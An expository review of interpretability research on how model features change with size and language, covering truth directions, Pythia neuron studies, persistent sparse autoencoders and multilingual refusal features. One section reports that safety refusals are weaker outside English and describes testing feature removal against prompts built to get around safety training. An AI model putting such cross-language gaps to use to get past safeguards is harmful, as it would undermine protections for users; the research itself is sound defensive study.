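A small model can develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer toy transformer that does so. In its training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so recognizing which kind of text it is reading helps the model predict what comes next. The model memorized individual facts within a few training steps but learned to separate true from false only much later. So if a small model lacks an abstract feature, the cause could be its data or the length of its training rather than its size, and studying only the finished model can't show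 which.

### Features that appear, split or stay the same

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared seven sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The comparison is cleaner than most because all seven models were trained on the same data. The researchers tested for more than 100 properties of text, including its language, the part of speech of each word and facts about the people it mentions. For each property, they trained classifiers that could read only a limited number of neurons, lowering the limit from 256 to one. If one neuron is enough, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that property.

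On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but this average hides three different patterns.

| As the model grows | Examples | Explanation that Gurnee and colleagues favour |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated neuron appears | Facts about people, some types of text | Larger models learn rarer and less useful features |
| A broad neuron gives way to several narrow ones | Words in capital letters | Larger models have room for finer distinctions, such as between abbreviations and shouting |
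| Little changes | Parts of speech, compound words | Even small models need these features |

A study of a small model would miss the first pattern. The second complicates the idea that size makes features more abstract, since a larger model can gain both abstract and narrow features. Dictionary features can also split into narrower ones, but here the researchers read the neurons directly, so the model itself must have changed. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

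An accurate finding about a small model can be misleading about a large one. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only on French text, and measured how much worse a model predicted French when they set one of these neurons to zero. The error rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000.

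The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons, and removing its French neuron has an effect 40 times smaller. Someone who studied only the small model might conclude that language models rely heavily on a single neuron to handle French. The larger model also has a French neuron, but the model does almost as well without it, presumably because other neurons carry the same information.

The study used an early version of Pythia that its developers have since updated, and the largest model it tested is small by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they might have missed something important about the largest models. They add that if larger models use more specific features, test texts designed for one model size may not suit another.

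### How long a feature lasts

The same model family provides a more recent comparison. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the sparse autoencoder so that a feature's activity can carry over from one token to the next. Each feature *i* has a running value *h*, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the model's internal state:

$$h_i^{(t)} = \lambda_i\,h_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_i)\,a_i^{(t)}$$

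Here *a* is the feature's activity on the current token *t*, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each feature. If *λ* is 0, the feature depends only on the current token. If *λ* is close to 1, the feature's past activity fades slowly.

Features with a high *λ* tend to respond to the subject of a passage, such as cosmology or population studies of cancer, while those with a low *λ* respond to particular strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." in patent references.

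Luo and colleagues trained one such autoencoder for each of ten models: seven sizes of Pythia, two of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. The median *λ* generally rose with the number of parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across all ten models and 0.89 within Pythia. Among seven models, a correlation of 0.89 would result from swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a perfect ordering.

The rank correlation doesn't show how large the change is, so the table gives *λ* for a typical feature and for one of the most persistent 5%, along with the fraction of a burst of activity that would remain three tokens later (*λ*³).

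| | Median *λ* | Remaining after three tokens | *λ* at the 95th percentile | Remaining after three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.125 | 0.2% | 0.445 | 9% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.338 | 4% | 0.622 | 24% |

Even in the largest model, a typical feature's carried-over activity is nearly gone after three tokens unless something in the text renews it. The increase matters more for the small group of persistent features that follow a subject.

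Part of the trend could come from the autoencoders used to find the features. Every dictionary had 16,384 features, with about 20 newly active on each token, whatever the size of the model. With these settings, the autoencoder accounted for about 93% of the variation in the internal states of Pythia-160M, but only about 73% for Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary that is small for its model tends to miss specific features, which here are the short-lived ones. Larger models might therefore seem to have more persistent features only because their dictionaries missed more of the short-lived ones. Training dictionaries of several sizes for each model would test this.

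Luo and colleagues call their comparison an initial analysis. They suggest that larger models have more capacity to keep track of long texts, but leave testing this to future work. If the trend holds, small models will be poorly suited to studying features that follow a topic, a style or a task through a long document. The study compared only how long features persist, so it doesn't show whether the longer-lasting features are also shared across languages.

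### When a narrow feature looks general

Researchers can easily give a feature too broad a label, because they usually see only the examples they thought to collect. Gurnee and colleagues use two measures to detect this. Precision is the proportion of the tokens activating a neuron that have a given property, and recall is the proportion of tokens with that property that activate the neuron. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the property. For example, a neuron in Pythia 6.9B found in a search for verbs responds to most verbs but not to passive ones.

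Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can also be misleading. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But when researchers searched 10 billion tokens for the texts that activate it most strongly, 16 of the top 20 contained the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples would conclude that the neuron responds specifically to German.

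Results can also depend on the choice of prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that set the language of the answer to "the opposite of small" include early ones that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found similar early features in much smaller models on similar prompts, but did not find them consistently on other kinds of text. This suggests that the mechanism exists in models of very different sizes, but it may be specific to completing quotations, and models may choose their output language differently in other kinds of text.

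Studying a model only in English can also miss processing that other languages require. In the same study, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was balanced across languages. The model's layers up to layer 3 had to put these words back together before the model could do much with their meaning. English needs less of this processing, so a description of the early layers based on English would leave out most of what they do for Arabic.

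### Safety features in eight languages

Mistakes about which features are general matter most when someone wants to change a model's behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals are often less reliable outside English. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined the features involved in refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using 7,745 English questions about harmful or ethically doubtful uses of technology and their translations into seven other languages.

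At each layer and in each language, they selected the five features whose activity best predicted a harmful answer ("harm features") and the five that best predicted a safe answer or a refusal ("harmless features"). They calculated the overlap score between the sets for two languages. Two sets of five that share one feature score 0.11, and two that share three score 0.43.

| Model | Highest scores reported for harm features, last third of layers | Highest scores reported for harmless features, last third of layers |
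|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.30 | Near zero for most pairs |

In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, languages share harmless features more than harm features, while in Gemma they share harm features more. The paper's discussion is inconsistent on this point, since one passage says refusals should be harder to transfer than harm detection in Llama and Qwen, but the scores suggest they should be easier.

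The differences between models are larger than those between the two kinds of feature. In Qwen, some pairs of languages share more than three of the five features on average, while in Llama even the closest pairs share about one or fewer. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so size can't explain this. Qwen's dictionaries were the largest, with about 115,000 features per layer against about 33,000 for Llama and 16,000 for Gemma. If the extra features had split by language, they would have lowered Qwen's scores, so dictionary size probably doesn't explain its lead.

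English shared the fewest safety features with other languages in all three models. Its highest score in the late layers was 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers who identify a safety feature in English therefore may not find it in other languages. One would also expect more sharing if these models simply converted the other languages into English. But the questions in the other seven languages were all machine-translated, which may have given them something in common that the English originals lack. The scores also cover only five features per layer.

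### One intervention, different side effects

Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested whether these harm features affect behaviour by removing them from Llama and giving it a separate set of prompts designed to get around its safety training.

| Language | Fall in harmful answers (percentage points) | Fall in text written in the right language (percentage points) | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.1 | 3.9 | 93% |
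| Arabic | 7.2 | 10.5 | 88% |
| Vietnamese | 6.9 | 19.5 | 80% |
| Chinese | 6.8 | 22.5 | 80% |

The intervention's intended effect was almost the same in every language, but its side effects differed. Testing only in English would show a modest gain in safety with minor side effects. In Chinese, the same gain came with a sharp drop in the amount of Chinese text.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute the difference to feature directions. In some languages, the harm features point partly in the same direction as the features that identify the language, so removing the harm features also weakens the language features. The average cosine between the two sets of directions was 0.18 for English, 0.33 for Arabic, 0.47 for Vietnamese and 0.41 for Chinese, which roughly matches the size of the side effects.

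In another experiment, they removed the Vietnamese harmless features and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama, even though the two languages overlap most in Qwen. Qwen's Chinese harm features point partly in the same direction as its features for the Chinese language, so inserting them also pushed the model out of Vietnamese. A high overlap score between languages is therefore not enough to predict that a feature will transfer without side effects.

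When the researchers chose features in Qwen that were nearly at right angles to the language features, the answers stayed in Vietnamese, but the gain in safety was smaller. Harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, whereas the original intervention reduced them to 15.6%.

Some of these gains may not be real. The three language models that judged the answers had instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe, so an intervention that damages the model's writing can reduce harmful answers without making the model safer. Only 64% of Qwen's answers were fully fluent after the original exchange of Vietnamese and Chinese features. Llama's harmful answers fell by 6 points while 98% of its answers stayed fluent, so incoherent text can't explain that result. It is still unclear why replacing one set of harm features with another should reduce harm.

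### What carries over

The finding most likely to hold across model sizes is that languages share the most features in the middle layers, while the early and late layers have more language-specific features. This pattern appears in both 178-million-parameter models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two languages also share almost no safety features in the early layers and the most in the middle layers.

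Qwen is an exception. Its safety features are shared most in the last third of the layers, and Bogdanov and Huang also found that sharing rose in the later layers of two smaller Qwen models. The findings cover different generations of Qwen and different types of features, so the exception is probably not an accident of one study. The 4-layer models don't show the pattern either, and a one-layer model cannot have it. It is therefore reasonable to expect shared features in the middle of a model with a dozen layers or more, but the later layers are worth checking too.

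Some features also seem to change little with size. In small and large Pythia models, the classifiers needed similar numbers of neurons to detect parts of speech and compound words. Gurnee and colleagues also saw signs in models of every size that the first quarter of the layers represents many more features per neuron than the rest. One reason is that these layers recognize many specific phrases, and since only one phrase can end at a given token, features for different phrases can share neurons with little interference.

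Findings about how a small model does something carry over to larger models less reliably than findings about what it can represent. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, information about a whole statement collects at the full stop. In the 70-billion-parameter version, this happened for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words. An experiment that copies or changes the model's internal state at the full stop could therefore work in a small model but miss the information in a large one.

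### Checks before generalizing

The most direct way to check whether a finding carries over is to test a second model size from the same family, which is practical with families such as Pythia and Gemma. Two neighbouring sizes may not be enough, because the Llama 2 results changed between 7 and 13 billion parameters and again between 13 and 70 billion. If possible, the sizes should span at least a factor of ten.

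A second language should differ from the first in script as well as vocabulary, so that a feature for word forms can't be mistaken for a feature for meaning. Researchers should search for the feature separately in each language, as well as checking whether the one found in English is active. If English has its own version of the feature, as the safety results suggest, that version might be inactive in another language even though the model uses a different feature there for the same purpose.

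Translating the same inputs keeps the content fixed while the language changes, so differences between two sets of prompts aren't mistaken for differences between languages. The translations need checking. Upadhyaya and Sikdar had people review 100 translated questions per language and found about 97% agreement. Translating some texts originally written in the other language into English would also help separate the effects of a language from those of translation.

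Finally, a causal test should intervene on the feature in every language and at every model size the claim covers. It should measure the fluency and language of the output as well as the intended effect. It also needs a control direction unrelated to the supposed feature, because a direction for likely text changed Llama 2's judgements of truth almost as much as some of the truth directions did.
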